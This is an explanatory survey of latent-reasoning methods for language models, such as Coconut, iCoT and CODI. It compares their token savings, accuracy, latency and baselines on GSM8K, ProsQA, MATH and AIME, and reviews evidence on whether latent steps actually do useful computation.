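# Measured token savings from latent and continuous-thought reasoning methods

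## What counts as a token saving

Latent reasoning techniques let a large language model do its intermediate work in vectors of numbers instead of written words. Reasoning models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer. This raises accuracy on mathematics, logic and code, but it is slow and expensive because the model produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their survey *Reasoning Beyond Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these tokens, such as "so" and "the", hold the grammar together and do little reasoning. Latent methods are designed to skip them, and researchers report large cuts in token counts. A cut in tokens can mean less text, less waiting, less computation or a smaller bill, but reducing one of these doesn't always reduce the others.

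### How a model produces a token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it looks up an input embedding, a vector that belongs to that token and no other. The vectors for the whole text so far go through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The vector that comes out of the last layer at a given position is its hidden state. To pick the next token, the model multiplies the newest hidden state by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*:

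hₜ = last row of Transformer(e(x₁), …, e(xₜ))

probabilities for the next token = softmax(W hₜ)

Here e is the embedding lookup, W is the matrix, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The chosen token becomes the next input, and the process repeats.

Each layer uses two vectors from every earlier position, a key and a value. These don't change when later tokens arrive, so the software stores them in the KV cache and computes only one new position for each new token. The cache avoids repeated computation, but the model must still generate tokens one at a time, because the input at position 501 is the token it produced at position 500. It can process a question's tokens all at once because they exist from the start, while a written chain of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 sequential passes.

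### What a latent step leaves out

A latent step drops the detour through the vocabulary. Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, takes the hidden state and feeds it straight back as the next input embedding. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

input at position t+1 = g(hₜ)

The function g either leaves the vector unchanged, as in Coconut, or applies a small learned transformation. After K such steps, the model goes back to ordinary text to write its answer.

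The model's layers run once per latent step, and each step takes up a place in the KV cache. A latent step therefore uses about as much compute and memory as a text token, so a method that reasons in latent steps saves only by taking fewer of them. Fewer may be enough if each step holds more than a token, which is possible because a hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers and a token is only one choice from a fixed vocabulary.

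In some designs, the number of steps does not match the number of passes, so the token count is a poor measure of the work done. Recurrent-depth models, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate branch of the field, run the same layers several times on one position before producing the next token. Other methods refine a whole block of latent positions together over several rounds.

### The measures, with an invented example

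This section uses a hypothetical model that scores 60% on a test by writing a 1,000-token chain and then a 100-token answer. Its latent version takes 100 latent steps, writes an answer of the same length and scores 48%. The question is 100 tokens long, one pass takes 10 milliseconds, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Q is the number of question tokens, L the number of tokens in the written chain, K the number of latent steps that replace them, and A the number of answer tokens. N stands for L in the written version and K in the latent one.

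| Measure | Formula | Written | Latent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | L / K | 1,000 | 100 | 10× |
| Output reduction | (L + A) / (K + A) | 1,100 | 200 | 5.5× |
| Accuracy retained | latent accuracy / written accuracy | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| Sequential passes | N + A | 1,100 | 200 | 5.5× fewer |
| Position-passes | Q + N + A | 1,200 | 300 | 4× fewer |
| Latency | passes × time per pass | 11 s | 2 s | 5.5× faster |
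| Price per 1,000 questions | input price × Q + output price × (N + A) | $5.60 | $1.10 | 5.1× cheaper |

The same model's saving is therefore 10× if we count only the reasoning, or 5.5× if we also count the answer, which doesn't shrink. The two figures are nearly equal on grade-school arithmetic, where the answer is two or three tokens. The price row assumes that the provider bills a latent step like a text token. If it bills only visible text, the latent version costs $0.60 and the saving is 9.3×, although the computation is the same.

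A position-pass is one position going once through the full stack of layers, and the formula in the table holds when each position goes through once. With recurrent depth, sequential passes and position-passes both grow roughly in proportion to the number of loops. Block refinement can use many more position-passes than sequential passes. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) configures PCCoT to refine 24 latent positions in three rounds, which makes three sequential passes but 72 position-passes. One setting of the paper's own method writes 2.2 tokens and still takes longer than the written chain.

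Papers also differ in whether they count latent steps as tokens. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) includes both latent tokens and written steps in reasoning length. Hao and colleagues count in a similar way, and the 8.2 tokens they list for Coconut on arithmetic are six latent steps plus 2.2 answer tokens. Ouali and colleagues list 3.2 tokens for a Coconut model and report its six latent passes in a separate column. Anyone comparing two papers has to check whether each count includes latent steps before calculating a ratio.

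*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses output tokens as a measure of deployment cost, arguing that latency and billing scale with them. This is reasonable for models that only write text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) is more careful and warns that generated tokens do not capture total computation, latency or energy. The warning matters much more for latent methods, which are designed to do work that produces no text.

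### Tokens per correct answer

It is tempting to fold accuracy and length into one number. Kaiser and colleagues define token efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens:

E₀ = 1,000 × share correct / mean tokens generated

*TRiMS* (2026) uses the same ratio, with accuracy as a percentage, and calls it "Intelligence Per Token". The inverse of this ratio gives tokens per correct answer.

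Tokens per correct answer can favor a model that is usually wrong. If a third model in the invented example skips the chain, writes its 100-token answer at once and is right 30% of the time, it uses 333 tokens per correct answer. The latent version uses 417 and the written chain 1,833 (1,100 / 0.60). The same thing happens with real models. In the measurements of Ouali and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to answer grade-school problems without any working gets 30.3% right with 3.2 tokens each, or about 11 tokens per correct answer. The same base model with a written chain gets 59.3% right with 27.6 tokens each, or about 47 per correct answer. The first model is over four times better by this ratio, although it fails on more than two thirds of the questions.

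The ratio is a poor measure of savings when a user needs an answer to one particular question, because using it assumes that the user can get more correct answers by running the model more times. Running a fast guesser many times might be worthwhile if the user could spot wrong answers without effort and each new attempt had a fair chance of success, but usually neither condition holds.

Kaiser and colleagues keep the ratio but split it into the share of runs that finish within the token budget, the share of finished runs that are correct, and the mean length. This makes the guesser easy to identify by its low correctness and short output. *From Long to Short* (2025) argues that tokens in wrong answers should also count, and gives every wrong answer a penalty equal to a multiple of the longest wrong answer's length. This exposes a model that writes long wrong answers, but a guesser's wrong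 answers are all short, so its penalty stays small unless the multiple is large.

The score of Du and colleagues does better here, because it subtracts a penalty instead of dividing:

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + mean tokens / 10,000)

The three invented models score 59.0, 47.8 and 29.9, with the written chain first and the guesser last. But the constants suit outputs of thousands of tokens. For a 25-token chain the penalty is about 0.02 points, so on short arithmetic the score is almost equal to accuracy. No single number seems to work across all output lengths, so it is safer to read accuracy and length side by side.

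### The test sets

Much of the evidence on latent reasoning comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with 1,319 test questions. Researchers usually train on GSM8K-Aug rather than on the original solutions. It contains about 385,000 problems that GPT-4 generated in the style of GSM8K, with solutions reduced to arithmetic.

*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) gives the working for one problem in three forms. Bella buys 18 packs of 12 chocolates and gives away 6 packs, and the question asks how many dozen she has left. The structured trace is three expressions: 18\*12=216, 216-6\*12=144, 144/12=12. A second version of the training set, GSM8K-Aug-NL, puts the same steps into sentences. The realistic trace, written by a small Qwen model that was not asked to be brief, has four numbered headings, repeats the facts of the question under them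 and ends with a boxed answer. The structured trace already leaves out most of what a latent method could remove from the realistic one.

GSM8K-Aug is also repetitive. Yerram and colleagues replaced the numbers with letters and found that 100 templates cover 53% of the training problems. The most common template, a single division, covers 24,353 problems. A model can solve many such problems by recognising the template. Papers often check transfer on three similar test sets: GSM-Hard (the GSM8K questions with larger numbers), SVAMP and MultiArith.

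ProntoQA and ProsQA test logic with made-up nouns so that a model can't rely on world knowledge. A ProntoQA question lists rules such as "each yumpus is a lorpus" and asks whether a statement about Stella is true or false. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more search. Its rules form a network of about 23 nodes and 36 links, and the model has to find which of two concepts a named person belongs to, usually three or four links away. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls ProsQA near-saturated for competitive systems, so it no longer separates good methods.

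MATH consists of competition problems for secondary-school students, and MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of it. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder. Each exam has 15 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a guess is unlikely to be right. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most papers use its hardest part, GPQA-Diamond.

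| Test set | Mean tokens written | Models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, structured traces | 25 to 27 | GPT-2, Llama 1B | Hao and colleagues; Yerram and colleagues |
| ProsQA | 49 | GPT-2 | Hao and colleagues |
| GSM8K, sentence traces | 70 | Llama 1B | Yerram and colleagues |
| ProntoQA | 93 | GPT-2 | Hao and colleagues |
| MATH, after training on own correct answers | 350 to 547 | Llama 1B, Qwen 1.5B | Yerram and colleagues |
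| Mixed mathematics and science, including AIME and GPQA-Diamond | about 1,000 to 111,000 | 15 commercial and open models | Du and colleagues |

The last row is only a rough guide to AIME and GPQA, because Du and colleagues pooled them with easier and harder sets, chose the problems on which models' outputs differ most in length, and counted the answer along with the reasoning. Even so, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 40 at the low end and over 4,000 at the high end.

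### What a fair baseline is

The comparison model should differ from the latent one only in writing out its chain of thought. It needs the same starting weights and training questions. *Tyler* (2026) also holds the tokenizer, prompt template and decoding settings fixed wherever a method allows it.

The model as downloaded is a poor baseline for measuring token savings, because ordinary fine-tuning can shorten its output without any latent steps. On MATH, the Llama model used by Yerram and colleagues generated 827 tokens per problem with 24.0% accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct answers, it generated 350 tokens with 23.8% accuracy. Comparing a latent method with the downloaded model would wrongly credit latent steps with that 2.4-fold reduction. Output can also get shorter between versions of a commercial model. Du and colleagues measured 28,582 tokens per problem for Claude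 Opus 4.6 and 7,481 for its successor, Opus 4.7, at nearly the same accuracy.

In the same way, a badly trained baseline distorts the share of accuracy that a latent method retains. Ouali and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out its chain of thought and reached 59.7% on GSM8K, where the paper on KaVa, a latent method, had reported 50.6%. KaVa scores 46.9% on that model, which is 93% of the lower baseline and 79% of the higher one.

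A fair comparison also needs a floor, which is the accuracy of a model trained to answer without any working. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains both a no-working model and a written-chain model, and measures speed against the written chain on a single GPU. In the invented example, the no-working model gets 30%, so writing the chain adds 30 points and the latent version keeps 18 of them. The latent version therefore keeps 60% of the gain, compared with 80% of the accuracy. The floor is higher on two-choice questions, where random guessing gets 50%. GPT-2 with a written chain gets 77.5% on ProsQA, so random guessing would retain about 65% of its accuracy.

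Extra positions give a model extra computation whether or not it reasons in them. To test for this, Hao and colleagues trained a version that replaces each latent step with a blank "pause" token. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* likewise compares its two-model systems with a single model given the same number of latent tokens. If the control scores as well as the full method, the design adds no benefit beyond the extra computation.

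## Feeding the hidden state back in: Coconut

Hao and colleagues published Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in December 2024. Many later latent methods are based on its way of feeding hidden states back in, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison. Coconut's main results come from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on GSM8K, ProntoQA and ProsQA.

### How the training works

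A pretrained language model has only ever received token embeddings as input, so it needs further training before it can make use of its own hidden states. Hao and colleagues do this in stages. They start with ordinary training on written chains, then replace the chain with latent steps from the front, one written step at a time. On GSM8K, two latent steps replace each written step. For the Bella problem above, the training sequence changes like this:

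| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18\*12=216, 216-6\*12=144, 144/12=12, answer |
| 1 | 2 latent steps, 216-6\*12=144, 144/12=12, answer |
| 2 | 4 latent steps, 144/12=12, answer |
| 3 | 6 latent steps, answer |

Some problems have more than three written steps, so an extra stage keeps the six latent steps and deletes any remaining written ones. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, training has six stages, and one latent step replaces each written step. The idea of gradually removing the chain comes from iCoT, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues that deletes the written chain token by token without replacing it.

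At stage k, with c latent steps for each written step and n written steps in total, the training loss is

loss = −log P(written steps k+1 to n, answer | question, z₁, …, z_ck)

where each z is a latent step. The loss covers only the text that comes after the latent steps. Errors in that text still adjust the latent steps, because gradients can flow back through them. A latent step therefore doesn't have to encode the written step it replaced. Any vector will do if it makes the rest of the solution easier to predict.

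Training is slow because an example with six latent steps needs seven forward passes, run one after another. A written chain needs only one pass because all its tokens are known in advance.

When the trained model answers a question, the software inserts a marker to start latent mode, runs a fixed number of latent steps and inserts a second marker. The model then writes its answer. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decides when to stop, but it worked about as well as the fixed count, so they kept six steps for all three test sets. An easy question therefore uses as many latent steps as a hard one, and the compression ratio depends mainly on how long the written chain was.

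### Results on GPT-2

The table gives accuracy, with the mean number of tokens in brackets. Latent steps count as tokens here.

| Version | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No chain | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| iCoT | 30.0% (2.2) | 99.8% (3.0) | 98.2% (8.2) |
| Pause tokens, no stages | 16.4% (2.2) | 77.7% (3.0) | 75.9% (8.2) |
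| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Latent steps, no stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Stages, no latent steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Stages, pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

Compared with a written chain of thought, Coconut cuts output by a factor of 3.0 on GSM8K, 10.3 on ProntoQA and 3.5 on ProsQA. On GSM8K it retains 79% of the written chain's accuracy. Writing the chain adds 26.4 points over answering without one, and Coconut keeps two thirds of that gain. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, which test logic, Coconut is more accurate than the written chain.

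Coconut's time savings are nearly as large as its token savings. Hao and colleagues ran one question at a time on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Written chain-of-thought reasoning took 0.26 seconds per question on GSM8K, 0.85 on ProntoQA and 0.47 on ProsQA. Coconut took 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15 seconds, which makes it 2.9, 7.7 and 3.1 times as fast.

### Which part of the method does the work

The last three rows of the table are ablations, versions with one part of the method removed or replaced. Two rows of the table use blank pause tokens, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every pause has the same learned embedding, so the model can process them all together with the question. The pauses add position-passes but no sequential passes, and the table's token counts exclude them.

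On ProsQA, staged training accounts for nearly all of the gain. Accuracy is about 76% without it, whether the model has latent steps, pauses or neither, and between 95.5% and 98.2% with it. With staged training, latent steps score 1.5 points higher than no extra steps and 0.4 points higher than pauses. The version with neither latent steps nor pauses writes only its 8.2-token answer, so it needs less computation than Coconut and is almost as accurate.

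Coconut's large gain over the written chain on ProsQA also seems to depend on using GPT-2, which often includes nonexistent links in its written proofs. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the comparison on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The written chain reached 95.2% and Coconut 97.6%, a gap of 2.4 points, compared with almost 20 on GPT-2.

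On GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy rises from 16.5% with no chain to 21.6% with staged training, 24.1% with staged training and pauses, and 34.1% with latent steps. Passing hidden states forward therefore adds 10 points over using the same number of blank positions, which is the best evidence in the paper that latent steps perform useful computation. The gain over iCoT is smaller, because iCoT reaches 30.0% without latent steps. iCoT probably beats the plain staged version because its schedule is more gradual. But iCoT does badly on a larger model. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.0% for iCoT on Llama 1B, compared with 30.9% for a model with no chain.

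Adding more latent steps doesn't close the gap to the written chain. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with each increase from zero to two latent steps per written step, then dipped slightly at three, where training became unstable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* extends the range from 6 total latent steps to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, while the speedup over the written chain fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times.

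### The parallel-search claim

Hao and colleagues offer an explanation for the ProsQA result. Each step in a written chain has to settle on one concept, and a model that takes a wrong turn rarely recovers. A latent step doesn't have this constraint, so it could hold several branches at once. They compare this to breadth-first search, which checks everything one link away, then two links away, and so on.

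To test the idea, the researchers interrupted the latent steps, made the model continue in text and measured the probability of each possible next concept. In one problem, Alex has direct links to four concepts. After one latent step, the most likely concept was one of these four, "lempus", at 0.33. After two steps, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which is reached through another of the four. A greedy search would have continued from "lempus". Across the test set, probability was spread over more candidates after the first step than after the second, which looks like a search that narrows.

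Later experiments make this explanation hard to accept for fine-tuned models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut off Coconut's latent steps early and found that on ProsQA the answer with zero steps almost always matched the answer with six. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the latent steps from GPT-2 and from three SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by at most one point. They also tracked which concept the model favored at each step. A written-chain model favored the correct next concept first and reached the final answer only at the end, as expected if it follows the links, while Coconut favored the final answer from the start. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate after each latent step is usually the final answer, so they reinterpret the narrowing in the original evidence as the model becoming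 more certain of an answer it already had.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* applies a similar probe to a pause-token model trained with Coconut's stages. The model shows the same search-like pattern, although it never feeds a hidden state back. When the researchers kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the stages, the pattern reversed. This suggests the pattern comes from the training schedule.

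The claim has some support in models trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues showed theoretically how a latent step could hold an average of all the concepts reachable so far, and found signs of this in a two-layer model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a similar result on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, where their two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without them. Models trained from scratch can thus learn to hold several branches in a latent step, but pretrained models seem to learn an easier solution.

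The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a modified Coconut on GSM8K for a few latent steps, let it finish in text and sampled 100 continuations per problem. After two latent steps, it produced 20 different next steps on average, compared with 3 when the earlier steps were text. That number fell as the latent steps continued, whereas a true breadth-first search would keep adding branches. The variety also didn't make the most common answer more accurate. After five latent steps, that answer was right on 39% of problems, compared with 44% for text, even though at least one of the 100 samples was right on 69%, compared with 44% for text.

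### Whether latent steps affect the answer

The most skeptical results come from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They reproduced Coconut on GPT-2 and got almost the same accuracy as Hao and colleagues on all three test sets, so the dispute is about what the latent steps do. They then trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA and interfered with the reasoning in two ways.

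The perturbation test used a simple classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the model's hidden states. While the model reasoned about a harmful request, its vectors were nudged just far enough for the classifier to classify the request as harmless, and GPT-4o judged whether the response had changed as intended. With Llama 3 8B, nudging the written chain worked 50% of the time, and nudging the latent steps worked 5% of the time. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58% and 0%. The difference was small for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 12% and 10%.

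The swap test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and replaced the model's reasoning on each question with its reasoning from a different question. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with another question's written chain, but stayed at about 61% with another question's latent steps. Across the four models, swapping latent steps changed 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written chains changed 53% to 75%.

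These tests show that a model's latent steps can have very little effect. They are weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the models had learned their latent steps on ProntoQA, where GPT-2 does just as well without them. There was little reason to expect useful latent steps to develop, and even less reason to expect them to help on MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, they gave each training question an added passage that hinted at the correct answer. The resulting model scored nearly 100% when the test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no passage and almost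 0% when the passage hinted at a wrong one. A model trained without the hints scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

A written-chain model trained on the same hints might have learned the same shortcut, and the paper has no full control for this. The closest comparison is the first epoch of training, which has no latent steps. About 20% of the errors in that epoch followed the misleading hint, and nearly all of them did from the second epoch onward. But the model had also seen the hints twice by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of latent steps from that of more training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their account of why Coconut relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

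*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* objects to sorting latent steps into used and unused, because a model may use its latent steps when they are present and solve the problem another way when they are missing. It reports supporting evidence from ProsQA, where strongly amplifying the most sensitive directions in the latent vectors changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. This is a fair point about how the model works, but it matters less for measuring savings, because if accuracy is the same without the latent steps, they add computation without improving accuracy.

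On GSM8K the latent steps do help, at least in GPT-2. The same paper reports that removing them lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could also read some of the intermediate results. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. When they converted each latent step to its most likely token, the tokens included 30, 40 and 70 (the two subtotals and the answer). Among correctly answered problems, they found the full solution in the latent steps for 99% of two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. Their search can miss valid solutions, so the true figures may be higher, but the decline suggests that the model has trouble fitting longer chains into six latent steps.

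The latent steps matter less in a larger model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent step with the average vector for that position, which removes everything specific to the question. GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 26 points and Llama 1B's by 5.8. Cui and colleagues added heavy random noise to the latent steps, which cut GPT-2's accuracy from 34.1% to 3.8% but Llama 1B's only from 37.0% to 20.6%. The Llama version seems to get many of its correct answers without its latent steps.

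### Coconut on larger models

Hao and colleagues tried Coconut on two larger Llama models but did not report a written-chain baseline for either. Other groups have since run Coconut as a comparison for their own methods. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Coconut to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on competition mathematics.

| Model | Test | Written chain | Coconut | No chain | Reported by |
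|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8K | 42.9% | 34.1% | 16.5% | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 61.9% | 45.3% | not given | Yerram and colleagues |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 61.7% | 37.0% | not given | Cui and colleagues |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 59.4% | 35.7% | 30.1% | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
| Llama 3B | GSM8K | not given | 31.7% | 26.0% | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | not given | 43.6% | 42.2% | Hao and colleagues |
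| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 78.2% | 51.4% | not given | Zou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 13.1% | not given | Zou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | 83.8% | 61.2% | not given | Zou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 30.8% | 16.3% | not given | Zou and colleagues |

The 45.3% for Llama 1B is probably high. Yerram and colleagues took it from the CODI paper, whose own method trains latent steps by distillation, rather than running Coconut themselves. The two groups that retrained the model got 35.7% and 37.0%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the CODI team used different training settings, and note that their own lower figure fits better with the 31.7% that Hao and colleagues got on a model three times the size. Accuracy retained is 73% using the 45.3% figure and 60% using either of the lower ones.

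Coconut's accuracy gain over answering directly shrinks even more on larger models, from 17.6 points on GPT-2 to 5.6 on Llama 1B in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's run, 5.7 on Llama 3B and 1.4 on Llama 8B. The token saving hardly changes. On Llama 1B, Dilgren and Wiegreffe counted 29.7 tokens for the written chain and 10.2 for Coconut, a 2.9-fold cut. But answering directly took 4.2 tokens and was only 5.6 points less accurate than Coconut.

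There are two main explanations for the poor scaling. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have had so much training on text that switching them to latent steps is harder. Shen and colleagues argue that the model forgets what it learned in one training stage as it moves to the next. Cui and colleagues tested something close to this by mixing examples from earlier stages into the later ones. GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 41.1%, close to the 43.6% they measured for the written chain. Llama 1B's accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 39.7%, still 22 points below the written chain. Forgetting therefore accounts for most of the gap on GPT-2 but not on the larger model.

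The Qwen3 results are the closest Coconut has come to a test on hard problems. With the 8B model, Coconut retains 66% of the accuracy of text fine-tuning on MATH500, 44% on AIME 2025 and 34% on AIME 2026, where it scores 9.6% against 28.3%. With the 14B model, the shares are somewhat higher, at 73%, 53% and 48%. Part of the gap may arise because Zou and colleagues trained the text baseline to call tools such as a Python interpreter. Coconut also trails on GPQA-Diamond, where the 8B version scores 26.8% against 32.3% for text fine-tuning, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

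## Distilling written chains into hidden states

Coconut's training doesn't specify what a latent step should hold, and the model often doesn't need its latent steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, removed every latent step from a Coconut-style model, and only 10.7% of its answers changed.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. Here, the teacher writes out its reasoning chain and the student does not. The student's training target may be the teacher's hidden states, its cached keys and values, or the text of the chain.

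### Copying a teacher's hidden states

The idea is older than Coconut. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to answer directly, with no latent steps in the sequence. A transformer computes along the text, token by token, and also upward through its layers. Deng and colleagues tried to move the reasoning from the text into the layers, and called the result implicit chain of thought.

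The teacher is a GPT-2 model that writes its chain. It produces one hidden state for every layer and every token, which makes a grid of L layers by T tokens. The student receives only L of these vectors, one per layer, taken along the diagonal. The lowest layer's vector comes from the start of the chain and the top layer's from near the end. For layer l, the vector comes from token

t_l = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T)

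where Δ is a spacing that stretches the diagonal over longer chains. On four-digit multiplication, the diagonal gave 100% validation accuracy, while the vectors from the first token alone gave 29.9%.

The student first learns to produce the answer with the teacher's vectors inserted into its layers, just after the question. These vectors aren't available at test time, so a second network, the emulator, learns to predict them from the question. Deng and colleagues then connect the emulator to the student and train both on the final answers.

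Word problems are harder because one problem can have several correct chains. If Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30+25 or 25+30. An emulator that minimizes squared error will predict the average of the two hidden states, which matches neither chain. Deng and colleagues therefore let the emulator choose among several candidate vectors, each tied to a possible token. This raised GPT-2 Small's (124 million parameters) validation accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%.

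| Task | Model | No chain | Implicit | Written chain | Speed relative to written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 3.9× |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 100% | 5.1× |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Medium | 2% | 96% | 100% | 5.2× |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 41% | about 8× |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 44% | about 8× |

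Accuracy on five-digit multiplication rises from 10% with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, to 96% with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24. This suggests that depth limits the method, because the number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence when it reasons only through its layers.

The written chains used here for GSM8K are sentences, with a median of 59 tokens before a two-token answer. Removing the chain cuts output about 30-fold but makes the model only about 8 times as fast. Even a model with no chain and no emulator is only about 12 times as fast as the written version, because some of the work, such as reading the question, stays the same. Accuracy is also poor. GPT-2 Medium keeps half of the written chain's accuracy, but less than a fifth of the chain's gain over answering directly.

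The final system also does not copy the teacher closely. Before joint training, the emulator's choices looked like the teacher's written steps, but the combined system got only 9.4% on GSM8K with GPT-2 Medium. Joint training raised this to 21.9%, and afterward the choices were no longer readable. The teacher's hidden states seem to serve mainly as a starting point.

### Deleting the chain gradually

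Deng's next method, iCoT, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), uses only a written chain, which gets shorter at each training stage. It needs no emulator or hidden-state targets. For 12 × 34, with digits in reverse order, the model first learns to write the partial products 84 and 063 and then the answer, 804. By the last stage, it has to write 804 straight after the question.

iCoT is as fast as a model that never had a chain, and on GSM8K with GPT-2 it scores about ten points higher than the emulator method. Its poor result on Llama 1B suggests that gradual deletion does not reliably transfer to larger pretrained models.

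Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine why gradual deletion can work. Both use parity, a problem that is very hard to learn from answers alone. The input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The model has to find out which k. Knowing only some of the k bits doesn't help predict the answer, because flipping any one of the others reverses it. Gradient-based training therefore gets almost no useful signal, and earlier work proved that such training can't beat guessing with a polynomial number of examples and queries. A written chain that multiplies the bits in pairs makes the problem easy, because each product depends on only two inputs.

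Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a transformer can learn parity this way and then answer without the chain. They arrange the products in a tree. With k = 16, eight products of two bits feed four products, then two, then one, which is the answer. The first training stage includes all the intermediate products, and each later stage blanks out one more level of the tree. After log₂ k stages, a model with log₂ k layers gives the answer in one pass, with each layer computing one level. The number of examples needed per stage grows only slightly faster than n², and the error shrinks faster than any power of n.

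The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- k is a power of two and a fixed fraction of n.
- Attention depends only on position, and a fixed function does the multiplication, so the model learns only where to look.
- Preset gates assign each level of the tree to one layer.
- A special attention mask hides everything except lower levels from each intermediate position.
- Training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update, which keeps finished layers from changing.

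The model therefore starts with the layout of the computation and has to find which two values to multiply at each point. The researchers confirmed the result with a four-layer model on 30 bits, 16 of them relevant. Each time they blanked a level, the loss jumped and then fell back, and the final accuracy was 100%.

Huang and colleagues keep the blanked positions and let the model compute in them, whereas iCoT shortens the sequence. Their model therefore saves sequential passes but not positions, which makes it closer to the staged pause-token version of Coconut. Parity is an unusually favorable case, because the tree reduces k − 1 steps to log₂ k levels. Reasoning in which each step needs the result of the previous one would not shrink this way.

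*Learning through Internalization* (2026) gives a related proof for a simplified one-layer transformer. The chain lists the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. Training removes this chain from the left until the model outputs the final parity directly. One layer can be enough because parity depends only on how many of the relevant bits are −1. Both proofs show that a model can learn from a chain and later work without it, even when it could not have learned from answers alone. Neither proof covers word problems or pretrained language models.

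### CODI and SIM-CoT

CODI, the method of Shen and colleagues, brings back Coconut's latent steps and adds a hidden-state target. One model plays both roles, with the same weights. As the teacher it processes the question, the written chain and the answer, and as the student it has latent steps in place of the chain. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

loss = teacher's error on chain and answer + student's error on answer + distance(h_teacher, h_student)

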